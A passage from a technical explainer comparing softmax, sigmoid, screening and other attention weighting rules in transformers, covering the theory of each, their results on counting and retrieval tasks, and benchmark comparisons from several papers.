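von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give the negative weights a purpose. Suppose the context consists of N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and the model has to predict the output for a new input x. A simple method is to fit a linear rule y = Wx by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts W in the direction that most reduces the squared error. Starting from W = 0, a single step of size η gives

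W = (η/N)(y₁x₁ᵀ + … + y_N x_Nᵀ)

This is the same sum of outer products as the memory. Applying it to the new input gives the prediction

Wx = (η/N)[(x₁ · x) y₁ + … + (x_N · x) y_N]

which is linear attention with the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query.

We can check this with two examples of the rule y = 2x, one with input 2 and output 4 and the other with input −1 and output −2. With η = 0.4 and a new input of 3, the weights are 1.2 and −0.6. The prediction is 1.2 × 4 + (−0.6) × (−2) = 6, which is correct. The second example has a negative weight because its input has the opposite sign to the new input, so its output has to change sign before it is added to the prediction. The example is still useful evidence, so a negative weight doesn't mean that a token is irrelevant or counts against the answer.

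von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on many such problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and continued to do so when they made the inputs larger than in training. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well.

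The evidence comes from small models and simple regression problems, and most of the experiments placed each input and its output in the same token. When the two were in separate tokens, a first layer had to bring them together, and training succeeded only with softmax in that layer. The gradient-descent account is compatible with Bayesian inference about the rule W, and Zhang and colleagues' formula for an exact posterior mean likewise produced a negative weight. But under this account, an individual weight is not the probability of an individual token.

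### What a negative weight rules out

The regression example doesn't yet rule out every probabilistic reading of its output, because adding the first value 1.5 times on average would also give 6. For a stronger case, take the keys of "chicken" and "road" from the memory example and a query of (1.5, −1.75). The scores are 1.5 for "chicken" and 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5 for "road". Suppose the first component of a value vector stands for "animal" and the second for "place", so that "chicken" has the value (1, 0) and "road" has (0, 1). Linear attention returns

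1.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1.5, −0.5)

The weights sum to one, as softmax weights do. But if exactly one token is the source, the expected value lies on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so neither component can be negative. If each token is independently relevant, each component lies between 0 and 1. Expected counts can exceed 1 but can't be negative. Since the two value vectors point in different directions, no other pair of weights gives the same output.

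Giving each token two counts, one for additions and one for subtractions, wouldn't save the count reading, because nothing in the head corresponds to the separate counts. The weight of "road" would be the difference between two averages, such as 0 − 0.5 or 2 − 2.5, and only that difference affects the output.

*Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) uses differential attention, with weights of the form p − λq, where p and q are two separate sets of softmax weights and λ is a trained number. With p = (0.9, 0.1), q = (0.2, 0.8) and λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.8 and −0.3. We can read p as a posterior over which token to add and q as a posterior over which token to subtract. The weight −0.3 combines the second token's probabilities under these two posteriors and is not itself a probability.

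Skianis and colleagues tested these weights in Backpack models with about 70 million parameters. A Backpack is a language model that gives every word several fixed vectors, roughly one per sense, and predicts from a weighted sum of them. In a sentence about finance, the river sense of "bank" can have a weight of −0.50.

| Weights on the sense vectors | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.60 |
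| Difference of two softmaxes | 23.52 |
| Raw scores | 26.67 |

Restricted negative weights helped, but removing all constraints on the weights gave worse results than softmax. In an ordinary transformer of similar size, replacing softmax attention with differential attention hardly changed the perplexity (21.00 against 21.09). Skianis and colleagues explain that an ordinary transformer doesn't need negative weights because it can subtract through its value vectors. If the value matrix turns "road" into (0, −1), a positive weight on "road" lowers the "place" component. A Backpack's sense vectors are fixed, so it needs negative weights to subtract.

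Other results on negative weights are mixed. *cosFormer* (2022) found that ReLU did better than two functions that let negative scores through. In *XCTFormer* (2026), a model for time series, allowing negative weights improved performance by about 1.3% over setting them to zero. A head can also subtract through its values, so a softmax weight of 0.9 on "road" needn't mean that the model resolves "it" to the road. The weight may instead serve to remove "place" from the head's output.

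### Screening: a threshold for each token

A weight could still measure relevance on a meaningful scale without being a probability. Nakanishi (2026) proposes such a measure in *Screening Is Enough*. The paper calls relevance "absolute" if its values lie on a fixed, bounded scale, don't depend on competing keys or the length of the text, need no adjustment for length, and can all be zero at once.

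The mechanism, screening, first rescales every query and key to length 1. The score is their dot product without the division by √d, so it always lies between −1 and 1. A trimming formula then gives the weight:

wⱼ = [max(0, 1 − (1 − sⱼ)/r)]²

The acceptance width r is a trained number between 0 and 1, and every score at or below 1 − r gets a weight of exactly zero. With r = 0.5, scores of 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give weights of 1, 0.64, 0.16 and 0. Another factor multiplies the weight and falls with distance, from 1 for the current token to 0 at the edge of a window whose size is also trained.

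The formula has a close relative in statistics. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between query and key is 2 − 2sⱼ, so

wⱼ = [max(0, 1 − ‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2r)]²

This is the biweight kernel, a standard way of weighting examples in kernel smoothing. In the earlier example of flat prices, a sale would not count if the flat's size differed too much from 70 square metres. Unlike screening, kernel smoothing then divides by the sum of the weights. Screening's weights all lie between 0 and 1, but Nakanishi offers no prior or likelihood that would make them posterior probabilities.

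This table shows part of Nakanishi's comparison of attention mechanisms. "Exact rejection" means a token can get zero weight because of its content, and "empty selection" means all tokens can get zero weight at once. Entmax is a variant of softmax that can give exact zeros.

| Mechanism | Variable total mass | Pairwise independence | Bounded weights | Exact rejection | Empty selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
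| Softmax | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax with a null option | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Entmax | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Squared ReLU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sigmoid attention fails the last two conditions because the sigmoid function is never exactly zero. A score of −10 with a bias of −8.3 gives a weight of about one hundred-millionth, but the token still contributes. This is a virtue from a Bayesian point of view, since a poor match rarely proves that a token is irrelevant. Weights of exactly zero are useful if we want to know which tokens the head excluded, but less useful if we want the weights to express uncertainty. Unlike screening, sigmoid and squared ReLU attention also need a term that depends on the length of the text.

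Independence also holds only for the weights. The total weight can grow with the length of the text, so screening uses tanh to keep the length of the head's output below 1. Suppose every token has the same value vector, of length 1. One token with a weight of 0.64 gives an output of length 0.565, and three such tokens give 0.958. The first token's contribution to the output falls from 0.565 to 0.319 when the other two appear, although its weight stays the same.

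### Twelve mechanisms beyond the training length

Nakanishi compared 12 attention mechanisms, including three versions of screening, in a transformer with 353 million parameters. Nakanishi trained each model once, on 2³⁸ tokens (about 275 billion) in sequences of 4,096, then ran two tests on texts of up to 131,072 tokens. One measured perplexity on long books. In the other, the model received a shuffled list of letters paired with six-digit numbers, such as "A=967892", and had to complete the number for a letter that appeared only once.

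Softmax, sigmoid and squared ReLU attention all failed beyond the training length. Without adjustment, their perplexity rose abruptly once the text exceeded 4,096 tokens. For the retrieval test, Nakanishi adjusted the position information in all three models for the longer texts, lowered the sigmoid bias and scaled down the scores in squared ReLU attention, but the models' accuracy still dropped rapidly. Three other mechanisms, which favour nearby tokens or use only those, kept a fairly stable perplexity but couldn't retrieve distant numbers. Full screening kept its perplexity low and answered every retrieval question correctly at every length and position tested.

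Sigmoid and squared ReLU attention weigh each token independently, and they failed along with softmax, so independence isn't sufficient. The three versions of screening show what else contributed. The most basic version has no window and uses RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that grows along the text. It avoided the abrupt rise in perplexity and retrieved better than most alternatives. Adding the trained window improved both results substantially. Replacing RoPE with a method that rotates only two components, and only in heads with short windows, then brought retrieval to 100%.

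Separate tests with Multiscreen, a language model Nakanishi built around screening, support the same conclusion. In a version with 286 million parameters, average retrieval accuracy was 98.8% with the new position encoding and 90.7% with none. With RoPE, the model lost most of its accuracy beyond the training length. Without the tanh limit, perplexity eventually rose sharply on long texts. So screening, too, needs something to control the scale of its output, which softmax does by fixing the sum of the weights.

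Much of the gain therefore came from the window and the position encoding. None of the 12 models combined these with softmax or sigmoid weights, so we can't tell how much of the rest came from independence. The threshold may not explain the rest of the gain. In the largest Multiscreen model, with 4 billion parameters, many heads learned an acceptance width close to 1. As r approaches 1, the trimming formula approaches max(0, sⱼ)², which is squared ReLU applied to queries and keys of length 1. The important difference from ordinary squared ReLU attention could be the fixed length of the vectors. Each mechanism was run only once, so small differences in the comparison mean little.

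Multiscreen shows that a language model can perform well with weights of this kind. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 53.7% on nine standard tests, compared with 52.4% for a transformer of the same size. But it differs from the transformer in other ways, including its output gate. Removing the gate from the 286-million-parameter version raised its validation loss from 2.487 to 2.536, even with extra layers and heads to make up for the lost parameters.

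Nakanishi suggests that absolute relevance should make a model easier to interpret, but does not test this. The formula supports part of the claim, since a token with a weight of zero contributes nothing to that head's output, whatever its value vector is. It is less clear whether positive weights measure the same thing in different heads, because each head learns its own acceptance width, r. A score of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.16 in a head with r = 0.5 and 0.44 in one with r = 0.9.

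## Tasks with one relevant token and tasks with several

In Nakanishi's retrieval test, one letter and its number contain the whole answer, while a head that interprets "they" needs the tokens for both birds. The better weighting rule might depend on how many tokens are relevant. Theorists can test this on artificial data, where they choose the number of relevant tokens and can often calculate the lowest error any method could reach.

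### One relevant token

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a task called single-location regression. Each input is a sequence of n tokens, which are random vectors, and a hidden index J is equally likely to be any of the n positions. The target is a number that depends only on token J, and a single attention head has to predict it without being given J.

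Two numbers matter for each token j. The marker mⱼ is evidence about whether the token is the source, and the content cⱼ is the right answer if it is. Both are components of the token's vector along hidden directions, which the head has to learn from examples.

The data has two versions. In the "spiked" version, the markers of irrelevant tokens have mean 0 and variance 1, while the marker of the relevant token J has mean √ν, where ν is the signal strength. With ν = 16, the relevant marker is usually near 4 and the others are near 0. In the "max" version, all markers come from the same distribution, and J is sampled from the softmax of ν times the markers. When ν is very large, J is the token with the largest marker.

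The spiked version has the same form as the earlier model in which each key is evidence about its own token, with exactly one source. A marker m is exp(√ν m − ν/2) times as likely if its token is the source as it is otherwise. The factor exp(−ν/2) cancels, so the posterior of J is

P(J = j | text) = exp(√ν mⱼ) / (exp(√ν m₁) + … + exp(√ν mₙ))

This is a softmax with scores √ν mⱼ. In the max version, the posterior is a softmax by construction. A softmax head that has learned the two directions therefore computes the posterior mean of the target, which minimizes expected squared error.

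Because exactly one token is the source, the exclusive reading is correct for this task, and the theorem shows what follows when it is.

### What the other rules lose

Duranthon and colleagues compared softmax with three alternatives. Their linear attention uses 1 plus the score as the weight, rather than the raw score alone, which would make the gradient towards the hidden directions zero at the start of training. Their element-wise rule uses a learned bias and the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. The third alternative replaces the exponential in softmax with softplus, log(1 + exp(s)), and still divides by the sum.

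They give formulas for the errors of linear and softmax attention. We can also find the best possible element-wise rule, by minimizing the same error over all functions of a token's own marker. The best weight turns out to be the probability that the token is the source, given only its own marker. For spiked data that is

wⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(√ν mⱼ − ν/2 − log(n − 1))))

So the best element-wise rule is sigmoid attention with a bias containing almost the same −log n term that Ramapuram and colleagues recommend. The table shows the resulting errors, scaled so that always guessing zero has an error of 1.

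| Data | Linear | Best element-wise rule | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiked, 2 tokens, ν = 4 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.116 |
| Spiked, 2 tokens, ν = 16 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Max, 2 tokens, very large ν | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Max, 10 tokens, very large ν | 0.663 | 0.474 | 0 |
| Max, 100 tokens, very large ν | 0.927 | 0.497 | 0 |

With two tokens in the spiked version, sigmoid attention needs exactly twice the signal strength to match softmax. A low marker on one token makes the other more likely to be the source, which softmax can use and an element-wise rule can't. But sigmoid attention's error still falls quickly as the signal gets stronger. This may be why Nakanishi's screening could retrieve a number perfectly with independent weights, since an exact letter match is a strong signal.

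The max version is harder for element-wise rules because a token's relevance depends on how it compares with the others. A marker of 2 is probably the largest of ten but probably not of a hundred. No element-wise rule can get its error below (n − 1)/(2n − 1), however strong the signal is, and this bound approaches one half in long texts.

In the numerical results of Duranthon and colleagues, the erf rule performed between linear and softmax attention, and it did worse when text length varied. An extreme case shows why. Suppose the markers carry no information and the texts have one, two or three tokens, equally often. The best guess is then the plain average of the contents, which softmax computes with an error of 0.389. An element-wise rule has to use the same weight at every length, and its error is 0.5.

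This disadvantage comes from the constant bias, not from element-wise weighting itself. If the bias includes a −log n term and the rest of it is very negative, sigmoid weights are almost proportional to 1/n, and value vectors with larger norms can restore the scale. Sigmoid attention then also reaches 0.389.

Softplus attention worked on texts of varying lengths, but fell further behind softmax as the texts got longer. If one token scores 8 and 99 others score 0, softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.968 and softplus gives it 0.104. For attention to be optimal here, the weights must therefore match the posterior as well as sum to one, and matching the posterior requires the exponential.

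These errors are for heads that have already learned the right directions. Duranthon and colleagues also analysed training on a limited number of examples, proportional to the number of components in each token's vector. They used the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and checked the predictions by training heads on texts of three tokens. Softmax had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested. It no longer reached the lowest possible error, but the gap closed as the number of examples grew. They did not include the erf rule here, so we can't tell from these results how sigmoid attention would learn from limited data.

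### Attention as a mixture of experts

A second theory seems to favour sigmoid attention. *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can learn from fewer examples than softmax attention. The paper describes a head as a mixture of experts, a model that multiplies the output of each of several sub-models, or experts, by a gate that depends on the input, then adds up the results. In attention, the gates are the attention weights and the experts are the value vectors.

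Their theorems concern a regression problem of this form, with targets

y = σ(s₁(x)) E₁(x) + … + σ(s_K(x)) E_K(x) + noise

Here σ is the sigmoid function, each score sᵢ is a quadratic function of the input x, and E₁ to E_K are the experts. K is unknown, and the learner fits a model with more than K experts by least squares. The theorems give the number of examples needed for the fitted experts to be within a distance ε of their targets.

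Extra experts cause trouble because several of them can end up as copies of the same true expert. Under softmax, two copies can share the weight of one expert without changing any prediction, for instance if each has the original score minus log 2. Two sigmoid gates can't do this if they depend on the input. When their scores are high, both gates approach 1 and their sum approaches 2, but a single gate can't exceed 1.

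Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish a sparse regime, in which the gates of all duplicated experts are constant, from a dense regime, in which at least one of these gates varies with the input. They consider the dense regime more realistic. The softmax figures below come from earlier work they cite, and τ is a positive constant.

| Type of expert | Softmax | Sigmoid, sparse regime | Sigmoid, dense regime |
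|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with ReLU | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² |
| Polynomial, including linear | up to exp(ε^(−1/τ)) | up to exp(ε^(−1/τ)) | ε⁻² |

Halving the error takes 16 times as many examples at a rate of ε⁻⁴ and 4 times as many at ε⁻². The second row is closer to real attention because a value vector is a linear function of its token. The difference between softmax and sigmoid is also largest in that row.

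However, these rates measure how well the learner recovers the experts, not how well it predicts. In the sparse regime, the sigmoid model's prediction error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n for n examples, even when recovering its experts may take exponentially many. Two copies that share a weight in an unknown way make the experts harder to identify, but they don't change the predictions.

Sigmoid gates can't split a true expert exactly, so in the dense regime the theorem measures how far the fitted experts are from those in the closest function that uses more than K experts. The softmax rates measure distance to the experts that generated the data, so the faster sigmoid rate is partly a rate of convergence to a different target.

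It is also unclear what would correspond to an extra expert in a transformer. In the regression problem, each expert has its own parameters, and the number of experts isn't known in advance. The tokens in a text all share the same query, key and value matrices, and their number is known, so a transformer can't divide one token's weight between two freely adjustable copies.

Yan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. With linear experts, the error in the parameters fell in proportion to n^(−0.46) for sigmoid gates and n^(−0.07) for softmax gates, where n is the number of examples. Ten times as many examples reduced the error by a factor of 2.9 under sigmoid and 1.2 under softmax. With ReLU experts, the exponents were −0.51 and −0.24. The data came from a softmax-gated model, and a sigmoid-gated model can't generally reproduce such data exactly, so its parameters may have settled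 quickly on values that predict less well.

They also trained language models with 1 billion parameters. Sigmoid attention scored higher on four of six standard tests and softmax on two, and both averaged 56.2%. If sigmoid attention learned from far fewer examples in practice, we would expect it to score higher after the same amount of training.

### Data that would reverse the result

The theorem of Duranthon and colleagues depends on exactly one token being the source. If we change only that assumption, sigmoid attention becomes optimal. Suppose each token in the spiked data is relevant independently with probability ρ, and the target is the sum of the contents of all relevant tokens. The posterior probability that token j is relevant is then the sigmoid of

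√ν mⱼ − ν/2 + log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The best guess is the sum of the contents weighted by these probabilities, which is what a sigmoid head computes. The bias now doesn't depend on the length of the text.

With two tokens, ρ = 0.5 and a very strong signal, the sigmoid head makes no error. The softmax head's error can't fall below 0.25, on the same scale as before, because softmax gives each token a weight of one half both when the two are relevant and when neither is. The right answer is the sum of their contents in the first case and zero in the second.

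Each rule is therefore optimal on data that satisfy its own assumption about relevance, and neither theorem shows which kind of data a language model's attention heads process. The early translation experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this pattern, since sigmoid did better than softmax on characters and worse on words.

### Counting matches

Counting is the simplest task in which every relevant token affects the answer. Suppose a head has to count how often "chicken" occurs in a text. Each occurrence has a value of 1 and a score of 6, and every other token has a value of 0 and a score of −6. The table shows the head's output for three texts: one match among 10 tokens, three matches among 10, and the first text repeated three times (three matches among 30).

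| Weighting rule | 1 match in 10 | 3 matches in 10 | 3 matches in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Softmax with equal scores for all tokens | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Softmax with an anchor token | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sigmoid, b = 0 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Sigmoid, b = −log n | 0.98 | 2.93 | 2.79 |
| ReLU, divided by n | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Linear, raw score | 6 | 18 | 18 |

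If a softmax head attends only to matches, it averages identical values, so its output doesn't depend on how many there are. If it attends equally to every token, it returns the share of matches, which gives the number only if the model also knows the length. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that softmax attention can't distinguish "10" from "1100" if the model has no information about position and every token can attend to every other. ReLU attention has the same limitation if its weights are divided by n.

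Under sigmoid attention, each match adds about 1 to the output. The same difference appears when the values are numbers to add up, where softmax returns their mean and sigmoid returns approximately their sum. But a later step can remove the count. For example, the head-wise normalization that Li and colleagues tested would make outputs of v and 3v identical.

A softmax head can recover the count using an anchor, a token that is always present with the same score. In the table, the anchor has a score of 6 and a value of 0. With c matches, the weight on the anchor is 1/(1 + c), so it falls from 0.5 for one match to 0.25 for three. The matches together get the rest, c/(1 + c). Either weight determines c. A start marker can serve as the anchor, which works like the null option with a fixed score. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses a start marker this way to obtain 1/(i + 1) at position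 i.

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) tested this in models with one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. For each letter in a sequence, the model had to give how many times that letter occurs, so the answer for "ABDDBB" is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The sequences had 10 letters from an alphabet of 32.

If the attention weights are raw scores and the letters' vectors are perpendicular, the feed-forward layer needs only one hidden unit. Softmax models without an anchor came close to full accuracy only when the layer had about as many hidden units as the alphabet has letters, in which case the layer acts as an inventory that looks up each letter separately. With a start marker as an anchor, one unit is again enough in theory, and the best trained model with two units was right 99.9% of the time. Behrens and colleagues found that this model used its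 attention weight on the start marker as a proxy for the count.

Softmax had an advantage when the vectors had fewer components than the alphabet has letters. Raw-score attention then counts part of every similar letter, which is the same interference that affects the memory matrix. Softmax can make these contributions negligible if the scores are large enough, so the number of components needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the alphabet. A sigmoid with a negative bias should also be able to suppress similar letters, but the experiments did not include one.

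### How far the anchor helps

The anchor's weight becomes hard to read when there are many matches. It falls by 0.083 from two matches to three, but by only 0.0001 from 100 to 101. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar method, in which the last token counts its own occurrences. It attends to all c copies of itself, including its own position, and gives each a weight of 1/c. A tag on the last position lets the model read off this weight, and a feed-forward layer then has to turn 1/c into c. They prove that the width of this layer must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

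A sum of sigmoid weights grows by the same amount with every match, so the model doesn't need to invert anything, but the weights must be very consistent. If the weight of a match can vary between 0.95 and 1, 100 matches give a total between 95 and 100, and the model can't determine the exact number of matches from that total.

In practice, softmax models count poorly, but it isn't clear that softmax is the cause. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count and found that their errors approached those of random guessing once the vocabulary was much larger than the number of components in the token vectors. The vectors then overlap, which would affect a sum as well as an average. They also tested four pretrained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and all four made larger errors on longer sequences. None of these experiments included sigmoid attention. *Counting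 and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) also reports that a standard one-layer transformer encoder failed to learn to count.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can, in principle, check any condition on token counts that combines polynomial inequalities, such as whether the square of one count exceeds the product of two others. The loss of the count in a single softmax average therefore does not limit what a whole softmax model can represent, but the model has to use an anchor or some other device to keep the count.

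In recommender systems, the number of matches can matter most. Someone who has watched 20 cooking videos probably likes cooking more than someone who has watched one, but a softmax head that attends only to cooking videos returns the same average for both. Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, dropped softmax from their recommender models to preserve the strength of a preference. An anchor could also preserve some of this information, but it would distinguish 20 videos from 40 much less clearly than one from two.

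### When one of several relevant tokens is enough

A task can have several relevant tokens without requiring a sum. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, studied a model that must decide whether a text contains a weak signal. In positive examples, a small, fixed number of tokens at random positions contain the signal plus noise. In negative examples, all tokens are pure noise. They compare this to looking for lesions in a scan, where each token is an image patch.

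In very long texts, softmax attention can provably classify perfectly if the signal is stronger than √(2 log n), where n is the number of tokens and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An element-wise rule and a model that averages all the tokens both need a signal that grows faster than √n. For 10,000 tokens, √(2 log n) is 4.3 and √n is 100.

Softmax succeeds here without using all the relevant tokens. The proof makes the scores so large that the head puts all its weight on the token with the highest score. If the signal is strong enough, that token almost certainly contains it, and one token with the signal is enough to answer yes. The result doesn't show that softmax is good at combining several tokens.

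The result for element-wise rules covers only S-shaped functions with a fixed, positive weight at a score of zero and no bias inside the function. About half of the noise tokens have positive scores, so thousands of them get substantial weights and drown out the signal. A bias can prevent this by shifting the centre of the function. With 10,000 tokens and a signal of strength 8, a steep sigmoid centred on 5.5 would let a noise token through in only about 1 text in 5,000, and would miss a given relevant token 0.6% of the time. If the centre rises with the text's length n, sigmoid attention also needs a signal of only about √(2 log n). So Barnfield and colleagues show that an element-wise rule needs an adjustable threshold, which sigmoid attention with a suitable bias has.

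A softmax layer can also handle several relevant tokens by using several heads, but only if the heads learn to look for different things. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extends single-location regression to several heads and several hidden signal directions. None of the heads specialize at first, but they then align with different signal directions one after another. Ordinary training can therefore produce the coordination between heads that a single-head model leaves out. However, Sagitova and colleagues note that many heads in real transformers remain redundant and learn similar representations.

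## Does sigmoid attention match softmax in trained models?

On artificial data, softmax and sigmoid attention each do best when the data fit their assumption about relevance. Nobody knows in advance which assumption fits ordinary text, images or speech, so researchers have to train models with both and compare them. Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple published a broad comparison as a preprint in September 2024 and at the ICLR conference in 2025. They conclude that sigmoid attention matches softmax as long as something keeps the attention output from becoming too large. Their results support this for some designs but not others, and later tests by other groups disagree.

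### What a sigmoid transformer can compute

Ramapuram and colleagues show that, in principle, sigmoid attention can compute whatever softmax attention can. Their universal approximation theorem covers every continuous function that turns one sequence of vectors into another, provided that the inputs come from a bounded region and that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. A transformer with sigmoid attention and four heads per layer can approximate any such function with an average error as small as desired.

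The proof adapts an earlier one for softmax transformers. It rounds each token's vector to the nearest point on a grid and gives every grid point a number. Attention then combines these numbers into one that identifies the whole sequence, so that feed-forward layers can look up the right output. When scores are very large, the sigmoid becomes a step function that gives full weight to tokens above a threshold and none to the rest. A layer can use this to pick one token and add to its number a multiple of the sum of all larger numbers. If the tokens have the numbers 1, 3 and 4, the sum for the first token is 7. The softmax proof instead uses the difference between the largest and smallest numbers, here 3, and needs only two heads.

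This construction uses one layer for each point on the grid, so three components with ten steps each require 1,000 layers. The theorem therefore shows that sigmoid attention can approximate all of these functions with enough layers, but not that a model of ordinary size can learn them.

Ramapuram and colleagues also limit how much a small change in the token vectors x₁ to xₙ can change the output. The change grows by a factor of at most

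‖W_v‖ × (A + 2A′ × ‖W_qᵀW_k‖ × average of ‖xᵢ‖²)

W_q, W_k and W_v are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A is n times the largest attention weight, and A′ is n times the sigmoid's largest slope at any of the scores. Because the formula contains an average, one unusually long token vector has little effect on the result in a long text. Comparable results for softmax depend on the longest vector.

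If no vector is longer than R, this limit grows with R² for fixed A and A′, whereas some inputs to softmax attention produce a factor of at least cR² exp(cR²), for some positive constant c. The contrast is weaker when A and A′ also grow. With b = −log n, they stay below exp(μ), where μ is the largest score, but μ can grow with R². The limit grows quadratically only if the text has a fixed length or something else keeps the scores small. Both results also describe worst cases, and when Ramapuram and colleagues measured the factor directly, it was well below the theoretical limit for both rules and lower for sigmoid attention with b = −log n.

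### Why earlier attempts fell short

A transformer layer adds its attention output to each token's existing vector. Before training, most attention scores are near zero, so a sigmoid head without a bias sums about half of every value vector in the text, whereas a softmax head averages them. In speech models, Ramapuram and colleagues measured sigmoid attention outputs with norms between 20,000 and 80,000, depending on the position encoding, compared with about 200 for softmax. They identify these large initial outputs as the main reason sigmoid attention had previously done worse than softmax.

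In a test with a single-layer language model and texts of up to 4,096 tokens, sigmoid attention had a higher training loss than softmax when the model encoded position with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys, or with sine waves added to the token vectors. Adding a bias of −10 to the RoPE version lowered its training loss to match softmax's.

The usual bias, b = −log n, approximates the constant that would make the sigmoid weights sum to one. For any set of scores, exactly one such constant exists, and it lies between −log(n − 1) − M and −log(n − 1) − m, where m and M are the lowest and highest scores. For 4,096 tokens with scores between −2 and 2, the constant is between −10.3 and −6.3, and −log n is −8.3. The exact value matters less than the order of magnitude. In models trained on texts of up to 512 tokens, results improved as the bias fell from −1 to −10 and got worse at −15.

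ALiBi, a way of encoding position, can also shrink the initial output. It subtracts an amount from each score proportional to the distance between the two tokens, with a different rate for each head. If the rate is 0.1 per token and all scores start at zero, a token 50 places back has a sigmoid weight of 0.007 instead of 0.5, and the total weight stays near 7 however long the text is.

Three other remedies act on different parts of the layer:

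- LayerScale multiplies each component of a layer's output by a trained number that starts very small, here at 0.0001. The attention output then enters the model gradually.
- Query-key normalization rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the dot product. With 64 components, each vector has a length of 8, so no score can exceed 8 unless the model learns a larger scale.
- Hybrid-norm rescales the attention output itself before the layer adds it to the token's vector. The older post-norm design rescales the sum of the two instead, and sigmoid language models did not train stably with it.

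In language models, query-key normalization made both sigmoid and softmax attention much less sensitive to the learning rate. LayerScale hardly affected sigmoid attention in language models, although it was important in image models.

### Language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters

For the main comparison, Ramapuram and colleagues followed the training recipe of Meta's Llama 2 but replaced RoPE with ALiBi. The sigmoid and softmax models in each pair had the same size, text length, position encoding, training data and type of normalization. The 1-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens and used query-key normalization. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over nine tests of reasoning and knowledge.

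| Parameters | Text length | Position encoding | Hybrid-norm | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | ALiBi | No | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | ALiBi | No | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | ALiBi | Yes | 50.2 | 49.4 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | ALiBi | Yes | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | ALiBi | Yes | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | RoPE | No | 48.3 | 50.6 |
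| 1 billion | 4,096 | RoPE | Yes | 49.6 | 50.3 |

The claim that sigmoid attention matches softmax is based on the four rows ending with the 7-billion-parameter models. Sigmoid attention matched softmax at 2,048 tokens but scored a point lower at 4,096, where the gradients occasionally spiked. Hybrid-norm closed that gap. At 7 billion parameters, the sigmoid model scored higher than the softmax model on seven of the nine tests, lower on one and the same on one.

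The remaining three rows come from additional experiments on the design, and softmax is ahead in all of them. The sigmoid model in the last row has no bias. In the fifth row, leaving out the bias would raise the sigmoid score to 49.4, still 1.5 points behind softmax. With RoPE and neither a bias nor hybrid-norm, sigmoid attention scored 46.0.

These results also show that ALiBi suits sigmoid attention better than softmax. Without hybrid-norm at 2,048 tokens, switching from RoPE to ALiBi raised the sigmoid score by 1.2 points and lowered the softmax score by the same amount. Using the same position encoding for both is a fair way to isolate the effect of the weighting function, but someone choosing a design would compare the best version of each. The best scores are 50.9 for softmax and 49.5 for sigmoid at 2,048 tokens, and 50.3 and 50.2 at 4,096 tokens.

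Ramapuram and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of random seeds for the language models (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights), so it is hard to tell whether a difference of half a point means anything. In the third row, almost half of the sigmoid model's lead comes from one test, WebQuestions, where it scored 16.0 against 12.9. Adding hybrid-norm to softmax with ALiBi raised the average by 1.5 points at 2,048 tokens but by only 0.2 at 4,096, which suggests that averages can move by about a point for no clear reason. On this evidence, the leads of 0.8 and 0.6 points are better described as parity than as an advantage for sigmoid attention.

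The 1-billion-parameter models of Yan and colleagues, which had the same average score under both rules, support parity too.

### Images, speech and two small tasks

Ramapuram and colleagues compared sigmoid and softmax attention in image models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used one training method that learns from the labels and three that don't, and training curves and final accuracy matched in all four cases. Both versions had LayerScale, and removing it lowered sigmoid attention's accuracy by about one percentage point. Another sigmoid model had no LayerScale but learned its own bias and a factor that multiplies the scores. It made no progress for the first 25 passes through the data but eventually did better than the standard versions.

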